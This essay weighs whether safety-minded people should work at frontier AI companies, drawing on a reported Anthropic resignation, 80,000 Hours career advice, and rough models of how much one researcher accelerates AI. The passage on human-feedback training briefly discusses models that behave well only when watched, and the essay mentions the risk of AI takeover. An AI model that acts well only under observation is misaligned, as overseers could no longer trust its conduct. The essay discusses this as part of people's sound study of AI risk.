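Employees can make their work look less like an endorsement of the company by speaking candidly. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that the field still lacks a dependable method of alignment and that existing techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reported. People who read that are unlikely to think that experts have solved alignment. But such candor may also make the company seem more honest than its rivals, and so more trustworthy, whereas a public resignation is much harder to mistake for an endorsement.

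### Working for restraint from outside

Coxon now thinks only political action will slow the companies. "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem," he told AFP, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). At Stanford he said that protesting against companies is less effective than organising nationally, and that the world ultimately needs coordination between states. He would limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI, and an international body would enforce the limit by monitoring how chips are used.

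People with no stake in the companies are better placed to campaign for such a limit, because nobody can accuse them of protecting their shares or trying to handicap a competitor. But people who resign may still own shares. Coxon had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him whether that undermined his credibility. Coxon called the shares "blood money" and said he was keeping them, as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* recounts. A few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations.

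The 5% limit would also require people with enough expertise to design the monitoring, recognise a disguised training run and explain the results to ministers. The concentration of safety talent at Anthropic, which also worries Carlsmith, matters most here, because a government without its own experts has to rely on the companies' accounts of their models. Benton's move to METR shifted a little of that talent to an organisation that examines several companies' models.

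Defenders of company jobs reply that the most useful knowledge is inside the companies. Zarkesh says that the losses of base models, and how fast they are improving, are among the industry's most closely guarded facts, and a regulator would want to know them. Someone who left in 2026 will know less and less about the newest models. One answer is that companies can publish the information, as OpenAI did, or that a law can make them. Another is that some people could work at a company for a while and then take what they learned to a government.

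Coxon's advice to students is close to that second answer. He said that students with technical skills have about a year to contribute at frontier companies before recursive self-improvement takes over, and that "after that, it's all politics for all of us".

### What Hubinger and Coxon agree on

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the resignation post, "Jacob is correct here". He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

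The man who left and the man who stayed agree that AI could kill everyone, that nobody at Anthropic yet knows how to prevent it, and that recursive self-improvement is the main danger. Other employees share much of this view. Marks, speaking for himself, said that developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior people worry more. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

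Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the situation as a trap in which everyone seems to believe in the risk but nobody believes they can stop alone. In her reading, Hubinger considers that reasoning a good enough basis to keep working, and Coxon does not.

They also seem to judge the company by different standards. Hubinger says Anthropic is trying its best, and Coxon says it is not acting responsibly. Both could be right, because a company might do everything the race allows and still fall far short of what the danger requires. People will tend to think well of Anthropic if they compare it with its rivals, but not if they compare it with a world that agreed to wait.

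Their jobs also differed, and a person could consistently believe that pretraining researchers should resign and alignment researchers should stay. Coxon's case doesn't quite fit this distinction, since he had already moved to safety research before he left.

### Who would be left?

When worried people leave, less careful people may replace them, which matters more in some jobs than in others. Whoever took over Coxon's pretraining work would probably have done much the same thing, and a pretraining researcher's private fears do little to make a model safer. But a safety team that loses its most worried members may stop looking for certain problems. The most worried people also have the strongest reason to leave, and each departure makes the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, which may change the whole company.

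Those who favour leaving can argue that an employee gives up little by quitting if a successor would do nearly the same work, and that few people both know a frontier company from the inside and can speak freely about it. But the advantage of being such a person fades with time. Two months after a post that more than 100 million people saw, Coxon said he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

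Critics of the view that nobody should do this work object that it would abandon the safety teams along with the training teams. Its defenders can reply that safety research will not succeed in time, or that helping to build such a system is wrong whatever the results. They can also argue that everyone leaving together would achieve far more than one person leaving. A company that lost nearly all its alignment researchers would struggle to claim it was being careful, and governments would have to ask why they had left. Karnofsky's view that such a withdrawal would make things worse depends heavily on there being rivals who would gladly carry on.

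More evidence about those rivals has emerged since Karnofsky spoke in mid-2025. Within days of Coxon's resignation, the leaders of several competing companies publicly agreed that it was time to slow down. Their statements make it harder to assume that no rival could ever want an agreement, though they don't prove that the companies will slow down, and Coxon suspects that much of the talk is for show. Governments' responses were less encouraging. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed, and China dismissed the executives' warnings as "fearmongering". Coxon could take these responses as proof that the real obstacle is political, while those who stay could conclude that restraint will not come in time.

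Coxon said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. He said he might even go back. Ten days later, he told AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit. He said he would ideally do safety research there, but he thought there was not enough time left for it.

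## Judging each job separately, from safety teams to chip makers

In November, Coxon wondered whether he should have stayed at Anthropic to do safety research. He had spent nearly all his time there on pretraining. People who judge each job separately think this kind of difference can decide whether someone should work at an AI company, because one employee may raise the risk of catastrophe while a colleague lowers it.

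### Which company jobs pass

80,000 Hours favours jobs aimed directly at problems that could lead to a catastrophe. It recommends alignment research and related technical work, such as interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), because nobody has an alignment method that would clearly work on much more powerful systems. It recommends information security because thieves could steal a powerful model by copying its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. It also favours work on the procedures a company follows before releasing a model, and some jobs in governance research and advocacy.

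Its rule of thumb for other jobs is that, while nobody knows how to build transformative AI safely, people should not do work if a primary effect is to make it arrive sooner. 80,000 Hours thinks this rule is reasonable in many cases but not always decisive.

| Kind of job | Likely effect, according to 80,000 Hours | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and other technical safety research | Often reduces risk by more than it accelerates AI | Among the best jobs for people who suit them |
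| Information security | Makes models harder to steal, which helps at any company | Recommended |
| Release policies and procedures | Help the company notice and limit dangers | Recommended |
| Governance research and lobbying | Often useful, but the company is helping to write its own rules | Some jobs recommended |
| Larger models, better architectures, improved hardware | Direct acceleration | Avoid, unless one trusts the company a great deal |
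| Fine-tuning and applications | Less direct acceleration, though good products attract investment | Depends on the work |
| Product, sales, communications, fundraising, HR and most operations | Acceleration through the company's success | Avoid, unless one trusts the company a great deal |

The exception for trusted companies is demanding, since a person should "feel awesome" about the company's leadership and structures being a force for good. A smaller exception covers support jobs that mainly help a safety team, such as coordinating its work with the rest of the company.

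A job's title doesn't always show which row it belongs in. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, as IBTimes UK's *A $555,000 Job Is Up in OpenAI* reported. The new head would develop safety tests, work out how people could misuse the models and design protections. Altman's announcement described the aim as limiting the harms in a way that "lets us all enjoy the tremendous benefits". This is safety work, but a protection that makes a model safe enough to sell also helps the company sell it. A candidate would want to know whether the new head can delay a release when the tests go badly.

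Lobbying is even harder to classify. In autumn 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law on AI. The draft would have let the government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington and showed that the danger was imminent, and the order would have lapsed after 45 days. States could no longer have required companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin thinks the draft would have made it extremely hard to stop a reckless company, although he understands why Anthropic does not want to give wide powers to an administration that has been hostile to it. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited the states. Someone who joined Anthropic's policy team to reduce risk could have ended up defending the original draft.

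Other critics reject even the recommended jobs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more researcher at a frontier AI lab is unlikely to improve the odds much. It adds that a company might forbid its staff to take an important alignment discovery elsewhere. If so, a safety researcher's best work could protect only one company's models.

A reader of the 80,000 Hours review in 2023 compared it to advising people on whether to work for an oil company, or for the Manhattan Project after a physicist had put the chance of the first bomb igniting the atmosphere at 10%. 80,000 Hours replied that a careful AI company, unlike an oil company, could do a great deal to reduce the danger. That reply is fair if such a company exists or could exist, but 80,000 Hours said at the time that it was not really sure whether any of the three leading companies was managing this.

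### Advice from 2024 and advice from 2026

Most of the review dates from August 2024, though 80,000 Hours has updated a few details since. Its comparison of companies and its estimate that transformative AI might arrive "in the next few decades" are now mainly of historical interest.

Its treatment of fine-tuning is also out of date. In 2024 many people thought that work after pretraining contributed little to the next generation of models. That September OpenAI released o1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves by trial and error. Other developers soon adopted the approach. An engineer can no longer assume that a job on the later stages of training involves only minor improvements.

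The organisation's newer advice is more urgent and sets a stricter test than the one from 2024. In October 2026 Wiblin suggested that company staff ask whether their current project is their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement or keep it from going catastrophically wrong. If it isn't, they should move immediately, according to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026). A safety researcher whose project does slightly more good than harm would pass the 2024 test but could easily fail this one.

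At the end of November, Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* asked people working on other problems to plan a move into AI safety that week. She thinks humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She relies partly on Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy), who thinks most people should try to influence AI companies from inside or outside, work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that will be useful soon. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommends.

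Zabel also thinks that for people already at a frontier company, how they speak up might matter more than anything else they do there. 80,000 Hours guessed in 2024 that employees should spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, because colleagues listen more to criticism from a high performer. Both can be right, because a new employee has to earn colleagues' respect before speaking up does much good, while someone who earned that respect years ago may have only a year left to use it.

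Career capital loses much of its value if there is so little time. The 2024 review told people early in their careers that what they learned in a job could matter more than what they achieved there, which is true if they have decades to use what they learned. But planning only for a crisis in 2027 would be a mistake. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks superintelligence could arrive that year but probably won't, objects both to plans that need more time than that and to plans that fail if events take longer. The engineer's safety offer does fairly well by this standard because the work could be useful immediately and the skills would still be valuable in 2030.

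### Eleven experts on capabilities work

Before its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and their answers appear in its *Anonymous advice*. The organisation deliberately approached people with different views, so the number on each side is weak evidence of opinion in the field, and the reasons they gave are more useful.

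Four of the eleven were against such work by default. One compared AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of profit. Another gave an example in which humanity survives for five years after inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a safety problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or ten years with one. Five years with the AGI would solve half the problem. The other half would need ten years of work beforehand, so anyone who brings AGI forward uses up time that researchers need.

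Five respondents were broadly favourable to at least some kinds of capabilities work. One thought that a junior employee would probably gain enough skill to outweigh the harm, even if capabilities work is fairly bad, but warned against fundraising and publicity. Another argued that researchers are poor at predicting which fields will matter for safety. For example, many safety researchers once thought interpretability was peripheral but later saw it as a valuable bet. The same respondent estimated that one more person adds about one part in 6,000 to the field.

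One respondent who answered favourably thought the risk depends mainly on whether the first few companies to build transformative AI can trust one another. In this respondent's view, a capabilities job would be justified if the employee, without deceiving anyone, made one major company think a rival was 1% less likely to betray it after building transformative AI first. A change of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. Nobody could measure such changes, but the condition fits Zarkesh's later worry that distrust keeps the companies racing. Respondents who favoured other kinds of capabilities work hardly mentioned relations between companies.

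The remaining two thought the answer depended on details. One would support a junior capabilities job only if the person kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risk, as protection against the influence of colleagues. The other said the claim that capabilities work is bad was roughly correct on average but too simple to be much use. This respondent would avoid work that removes an obstacle to AGI, such as making large training runs more efficient, unless it clearly helped alignment or the team could carefully limit the harm, but thought students should not worry because most of their projects have almost no effect.

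Even the strongest opponents allowed exceptions. The respondent who mentioned the asteroid would accept a job at a company that does not advance the frontier, publishes nothing and draws no new competitors into the field. Others might also call this capabilities work, but it would not help anyone else build a more dangerous model.

Several of the favourable arguments assume there will be time to use what one learns. The respondent who gave the one-in-6,000 estimate also believed that speeding up AI at that time reduced safety only slightly compared with how much being better prepared closer to the critical period would improve it. If Rodriguez is right that the critical period has arrived, that argument no longer supports taking a capabilities job.

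### Was human feedback safety work?

The best-known hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train another to give answers that the first scores highly.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, defended his early work on it in January 2023. He argued that researchers had to get a basic method working before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as judging answers that people cannot easily check. He thought the effect on profits was small because simpler techniques worked nearly as well. He also thought others would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable.

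Critics could point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with the method and released two months earlier. It attracted a huge number of users and a rush of investment. Most people find it hard to use a model that only continues text, and human feedback helped turn such models into an assistant that answers questions. Christiano's defence is strong if ChatGPT would have succeeded about as quickly with simpler training. Otherwise, the method may have left safety researchers with much less time.

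If others would have developed the method anyway, as Christiano argues, his team deserves less blame for speeding up AI but also less credit for making models easier to control. The team still deserves credit for whatever safety researchers learned by having the method earlier.

Two answers in the anonymous survey suggest better ways to judge the case. One respondent distinguished between making a model more useful and giving it a better understanding of the world, which many people see as the main source of misalignment risk. Alignment training mostly makes a model more useful, so it could help people with their work, including more alignment research, without making the underlying model much more dangerous. But another respondent warned that even work that only improves safety can do harm if it hides evidence of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise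 have held back. Training on human feedback could do both, because it rewards a model for answers people approve of, whether or not the model can be trusted when nobody is checking.

Christiano has since become much more alarmed. 80,000 Hours notes that he has been a senior AI official in the US government and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, he said in November 2026 that there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". He also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. His alarm makes any time lost to human feedback look more harmful than it did in 2023, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about the method, which he never presented as a complete solution.

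The engineer should ask about the actual project as well as the team's name. A safety team that makes a model pleasant to talk to is doing something close to product work. By contrast, a team that looks for cases where the model behaves well only because it knows people are watching is much less likely to speed up AI development, and could even delay a release.

### Chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so someone who makes chips faster or cheaper speeds up AI work at every developer who can buy them. Chip work is harder to defend than capabilities work at a careful company because that company's rivals can buy the same chips.

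Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated in April 2026 that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave American models a lead of about seven months. If each equal percentage increase in computing power adds about the same amount of time to the lead, a 1% increase adds roughly a day. A whole team might take months to produce a 1% improvement, but much of the industry would benefit.

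The same expertise is useful for controlling AI. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, explained how in *AI hardware*, which he wrote as a contractor for 80,000 Hours (IAPS, *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*). Regulators can count chips and trace them through a supply chain with few suppliers, which they cannot do with ideas. Engineers could help governments forecast progress, detect large training runs or build security features into chips. Coxon's proposed limit on training would depend on people with these skills.

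Grunewald estimated that in mid-2023 only the equivalent of three to 12 full-time people focused on existential risk were forecasting AI progress from hardware trends, and another 10 to 20 were working on other ways to govern computing power. One more specialist would have increased the total by between 3% and 8%. The figures are old and partly guesswork, but an engineer joining Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would increase its workforce by a smaller percentage.

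Governance work can go wrong too. Restrictions on who can buy chips may worsen international tensions or concentrate power, and people with bad intentions could exploit a system for monitoring chips. Someone who takes an industry job to learn about hardware may also end up staying for the pay. Grunewald sees jobs at chip makers mainly as a way to gain skills and contacts, and warns that these jobs could speed up AI. He is most enthusiastic about people who already have hardware expertise moving into policy. That preference makes even more sense now, because the expertise takes years to acquire and governments may need it much sooner.

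A chip maker's employees also strengthen its political position. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the company should be free to sell to China. According to Transformer, Huang has influence over American policy, chips determine which country leads in AI, and losing the American lead would be very harmful. An engineer who agreed would have another reason to work on chip policy instead of working for a chip maker.

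Jobs in data centres raise similar questions. The people who design the power supply, cooling and networks help developers train larger models, but the same buildings also run finished products and safety experiments. An electrical engineer will rarely know which of these uses a new building will mostly serve. The job does provide unusual practical knowledge. A frontier training run needs many chips in one place and a huge supply of electricity, so someone who has built such a site would be well placed to tell inspectors what a hidden one might look like.

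### Start-ups and investments

A start-up that builds a product on another company's frontier model usually accelerates AI by paying that company. OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. At that rate, a start-up that paid OpenAI $1 million a year would account for about 1/24,000 of its revenue. The effect would be larger if the product showed other companies a profitable new use for the technology, or if the start-up passed on information that helped improve the next model.

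The start-up's product also matters. 80,000 Hours lists companies that build AI products without advancing transformative AI as alternatives to frontier jobs, and mentions medicine and decision-making as useful applications. Employees can learn a lot about machine learning there, but they will probably learn less about dangers that appear only in unreleased models. They also have little more influence over the frontier company than any other customer. 80,000 Hours thought in 2023 that start-ups and large technology companies without teams working on existential safety were worse choices for most of its readers.

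Investors speed up AI most directly when they buy new shares, because the money goes to the company. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expected to lose $14 billion over the year. It therefore depends on investors to pay for its growth. A person who invested $100,000 would have supplied less than a millionth of the money raised, and someone else would probably have bought those shares otherwise. Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, but strong demand for its shares can help it raise money later.

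Small investors get no inside knowledge and practically no influence, but large investors and their advisers can get both. IBTimes UK suggests that a credible safety programme could matter to institutional investors when OpenAI sells shares to the public. A pension fund analyst who asked what happens when a dangerous model fails its tests might then get an answer that no outside campaigner could. The fund would still have a financial interest in a successful launch.

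Some people might invest in AI companies to fund safety work later. If AI advances quickly, their shares will probably rise in value, so they will have more to donate when that work is most urgent. The plan works only if they can sell in time and someone can still use the money.

### Earning money to give away

People with well-paid jobs in AI can also fund other people's safety work. How much a donor's job accelerates AI depends on the work they do. A salesperson at a frontier AI company speeds AI up through the same work that earns the money they donate, whereas a surgeon who donates to safety research does not.

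A safety job at a frontier company may pay as well as a training job. In May 2026, OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher at between $295,000 and $445,000 a year, which IBTimes UK compared to the pay of a senior machine-learning engineer. If the engineer's two company offers pay about the same, the chance to donate is no reason to prefer the training job. The chance to donate is at least a reason to consider a company job instead of the non-profit evaluator's offer.

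Ten per cent of $445,000 a year is $44,500, which would help a small organisation but not transform the field. Donors influenced by effective altruism give about $1.8 billion a year to all causes, according to a summary of an interview by Wiblin, and more than 10,000 people have pledged at least a tenth of their income. Shares in AI companies could add far more. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Not all of this will go to AI safety. Staff may also have to wait to sell their shares, and owning them creates a conflict of interest in the meantime.

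A donor can support work that no company would pay for, including campaigns against the donor's own employer. But the groups doing this work may need people more than money. Rodriguez says that substantial funding is available for good projects, but many safety organisations can't find the right people to grow as fast as they need to. If she is right, a capable engineer would usually do more good by working for one of these organisations than by funding a job it can't fill. Someone whose skills are harder to use there has a stronger reason to donate.

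### Where else to work

80,000 Hours lists government institutes first among its alternatives to frontier companies, particularly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They employ researchers and policy specialists, who can use many of the same skills as people at frontier companies. Because the institutes cannot match the companies' pay, they have more trouble recruiting, so a good applicant may make more difference there.

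Independent evaluators and research non-profits are a closer match for the engineer. Besides METR and Apollo Research, 80,000 Hours lists Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI. In November 2026, a METR report described how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and many specialists revised their forecasts after it. This suggests how much a few outsiders can achieve with good access. Thezvi complained that nobody should have needed "three people from METR" to believe what the companies were already saying about their own progress, but his complaint is also good evidence that people believe such claims more readily when they come from an evaluator. METR still depended on Anthropic for access, and the public version of the report was redacted.

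Universities offer more freedom to choose a subject, and 80,000 Hours mentions research groups at Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and New York University. But a doctorate begun now would finish years after the period Rodriguez considers decisive. Established academics are better placed because they can change subject without spending years on a new qualification. Shorter training programmes include MATS, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) describes as the largest source of new AI safety researchers.

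Think tanks suit people who want to work on rules for the whole industry. 80,000 Hours recommends the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, as well as the Center for a New American Security for chip specialists. Rodriguez also names the campaign groups Encode and the Secure AI Project, which push for strong state laws, and Nightingale and the Midas Project, which tell the public what AI companies are doing.

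These organisations also need staff who aren't researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* points out that reports achieve little unless somebody gets them to the right readers, and that every organisation needs people who can hire staff and pay them on time. Operations work can therefore be a good choice at an evaluator, even though 80,000 Hours mostly warns against it at frontier companies.

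Changing jobs can be slow and discouraging. Rodriguez warns that applicants may hear nothing back and people often give up once they see how much work is involved. Zabel's arithmetic is a reason to start soon. If only a year remains and it takes three months to learn the field and find a job, that leaves nine months for useful work, and waiting one more month loses a ninth of them. An engineer who already has an offer from an evaluator avoids most of that three-month delay.

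## How much one worker speeds up AI

One expert in 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey argued that a single person hardly speeds up AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by about 1/6,000. The expert added that this reasoning does not apply to large companies or funders, whose choices affect many people at once.

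The figure of 1/6,000 is a share of people. To convert it into an amount of time, we need to know how progress depends on the number of researchers, how far off transformative AI is, how good the new person is and who would have done the work otherwise. Conference authors are also a poor proxy for the staff of frontier companies, because many of the 6,000 probably studied problems with little bearing on frontier models, and some of the people who build those models rarely publish.

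### From a share to a number of hours

Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to N to the power *a*, where N is the number of researchers. If *a* were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But *a* is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. If *a* is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 32%.

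One more researcher then raises the rate of progress by about *a*/N. If transformative AI is T days away and the person works until it arrives, the date moves forward by about *a*T/N days. With *a* = 0.4, N = 5,000 and T = 1,500 (just over four years), that gives

0.4 × 1,500 / 5,000 = 0.12 days

or about three hours. These inputs are only illustrative. Someone who stayed for one year would account for about 40 minutes. But if only 500 of the 5,000 researchers work on the problems that determine the date, one more of them brings it forward by more than a day.

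In the same model, if 1,000 of the 5,000 researchers left and nobody replaced them, transformative AI would arrive about 140 days later. That is a delay of a little over three hours per person, hardly more than if each had left alone. So if leaving together achieves far more than leaving separately, most of the difference must come from how it affects governments, the public and other companies.

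### Researchers and computing power

A realistic value of *a* depends on computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much the researchers contribute. If a company divides its research budget well, the last dollar it spends on staff achieves as much as the last dollar spent on chips, so 1% more staff raises research effort by 1% multiplied by the staff's share of the budget. One estimate cited in the paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would make *a* about 0.33.

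An extra researcher speeds up progress less in AI than in most fields, because AI companies spend much more of their budgets on chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in general.

Even 0.33 is probably too high, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two thirds each year, while the computing power used in training grows four- or fivefold. These gains multiply, so we can compare their logarithms, and algorithms account for about 42% of the total. Multiplying 0.33 by 0.42 gives an *a* of about 0.14, which reduces the three hours to one. If algorithms instead improve tenfold each year, as a more recent estimate suggests, the result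 would be about an hour and a half. Accounting for duplicated work would lower both results further.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also attributes a small part of AI progress to human researchers. It roughly calculates that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 45% more slowly. The slowdown would be 50% if staff numbers made no difference, so growth in staff accounts for about a tenth of the trend. However, the calculation assumes that experiments drive algorithmic progress, so it is weak evidence that they do.

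Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The result is an elasticity of substitution. A company can fairly easily replace one input with the other if the elasticity is above one, but if it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more computing power.

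Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that good researchers can get by with fewer experiments. Their second model, in which experiments must grow along with frontier AI models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data cannot show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations, the headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company's research computing was a third of its training computing every year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

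If a company has chosen its mix of staff and chips well, one more researcher adds about the same in either model, unless the elasticity is exactly zero. The models differ much more about what would happen if the company added thousands of researchers and no chips. At a company that is already short of chips, though, a new researcher may mostly take computing time from colleagues.

The number of researchers is also changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier companies' total staff grew two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025. If the number of researchers grew from 5,000 to 12,500 in a year and kept growing at that rate, while progress stayed steady, the original estimate of three hours would fall to about 45 minutes. Such growth is unlikely to last four years, because it would require nearly 200,000 researchers by the end, but an estimate based on today's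 headcount is still probably too high.

### Average and exceptional researchers

These estimates are for an average researcher, and researchers may differ enormously in how much they contribute. Another expert in the 80,000 Hours survey claimed that the best ones "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress", but gave no figures. If 1% of researchers produce 20% of the progress, then in the three-hour example each of them would bring transformative AI forward by about two and a half days, and each of the others by a little over two hours.

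A rare discovery could speed up AI more than years of ordinary work. A third expert imagined an employee having a brilliant idea that would bring artificial general intelligence forward by six months. An employee with a one in 1,500 chance of having such an idea would bring it forward by about three hours in expectation, as much as the average researcher does through all their other work. The expert thought that telling the employer about the idea would probably do harm, but pointed out that the employee could decide whether to reveal it.

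Smaller discoveries are much more common. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. At the rates of progress above, a 1% saving at every frontier company would bring the final date about a day and a half closer, but only if nobody else would have found it in time. If a colleague would have made the same discovery three months later, the main benefit is the computing power that the company saves in those three months.

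### Who would take the job otherwise?

If the engineer turns down the training job, the company will probably hire someone else, so some of the three-hour speedup would have happened anyway.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the simplest way to allow for this. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If the next candidate would save nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. He applies the same reasoning to harmful work, such as engineering for a petrochemical company, where Sophie adds to the harm only if she causes more emissions than her replacement would. By this reasoning, if the runner-up for the training job would do 90% as much as the engineer, the engineer brings transformative AI forward by about 17 minutes.

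MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex. For example, the runner-up would otherwise have done something else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised what he called the "Simple Analysis" for considering only the first replacement, who leaves a gap that somebody else may fill, and so on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer would produce 100 units of progress a year, and that the runner-up, who works for a rival, would produce 90 in either that job or their current one. If the engineer declines, the runner-up takes the job, and the rival hires someone from a third AI company who produces 80. The third company then hires a newcomer to AI who produces 70. Each employer loses 10 units, so the field loses 30, three times the difference between the engineer and the runner-up. If the third company can't find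 anyone, the field loses 100, the engineer's entire output. The loss therefore depends less on the runner-up's ability than on whether a newcomer fills the last vacancy.

Economists would approach this through supply and demand. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many jobs come into being when one more person becomes willing to work in an industry. The extra worker lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and a few other people go elsewhere. In the standard model, the average number of extra jobs is

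*d* / (*s* + *d*)

where *d* measures how strongly employers respond to a change in wages and *s* how strongly workers do. If they respond equally, one more worker adds half a job. If employers respond three times as strongly, the worker adds three quarters of a job. Where the number of places is fixed, as for trainee barristers in Britain, an extra applicant adds none.

Some employers hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, and argues that someone who joins such a firm displaces nobody. A commenter replied that the firm's standard would probably rise as more good people applied, so others would eventually miss out. In the same discussion, Todd estimated that one more worker usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs. That estimate would reduce the three hours in the example to between 35 minutes and two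 hours 20 minutes.

Frontier AI is probably towards the upper end of Todd's range. Companies whose staff double or triple in a year are hiring almost as fast as they can, and few people have the skills they most want. But strong engineers can move into AI from finance or other software jobs, and a shortage of chips may limit how many researchers a company can use. Todd's range is also general and dates from long before the present boom, so it is only a rough guide.

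80,000 Hours used to give replaceability much more weight. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for sometimes suggesting that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero. It pointed out that employers may leave a post empty and that the top candidate may be much better than the next. It therefore treats a job offer as evidence that the engineer would do the work better than the runner-up. This evidence is weaker if interviews are bad at picking the best person, and 80,000 Hours accepts that they are imperfect.

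An engineer can get a sense of how much they would speed up AI by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. If the manager says the post has been empty for six months, the engineer has good reason to expect a larger effect. Whether a willing replacement would excuse harmful work is a separate moral question.

### When AI does much of the research

AI already does a good deal of the work at frontier companies. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how much it helps. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the increase at about four times. Another source found that engineers were merging roughly eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal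 coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster models are improving. The first two rely on workers' own impressions. An engineer who writes eight times as much code may be writing longer code, or may finish early and wait for an experiment. OpenAI's figure measures how much computing power the company uses, not what it gets in return. Cunningham and colleagues find the estimates hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

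If AI doubled the rate of progress, one more researcher would still increase that rate by the same percentage. But transformative AI would be 750 days away instead of 1,500, so the researcher would bring it forward by an hour and a half instead of three hours. The effect shrinks further if AI systems can do researchers' work. If they did as much as 45,000 people, the effective workforce would be 50,000, and one more person would bring transformative AI forward by 17 minutes instead of three hours, even before accounting for the earlier date.

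One worker could matter more if AI can do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks in which doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing less of another. If AI writes code almost for free but cannot tell which experiments are worth running, people who can tell become the bottleneck. In the model, advances in AI also shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. A researcher's effect might therefore grow for a while and then fall almost to nothing.

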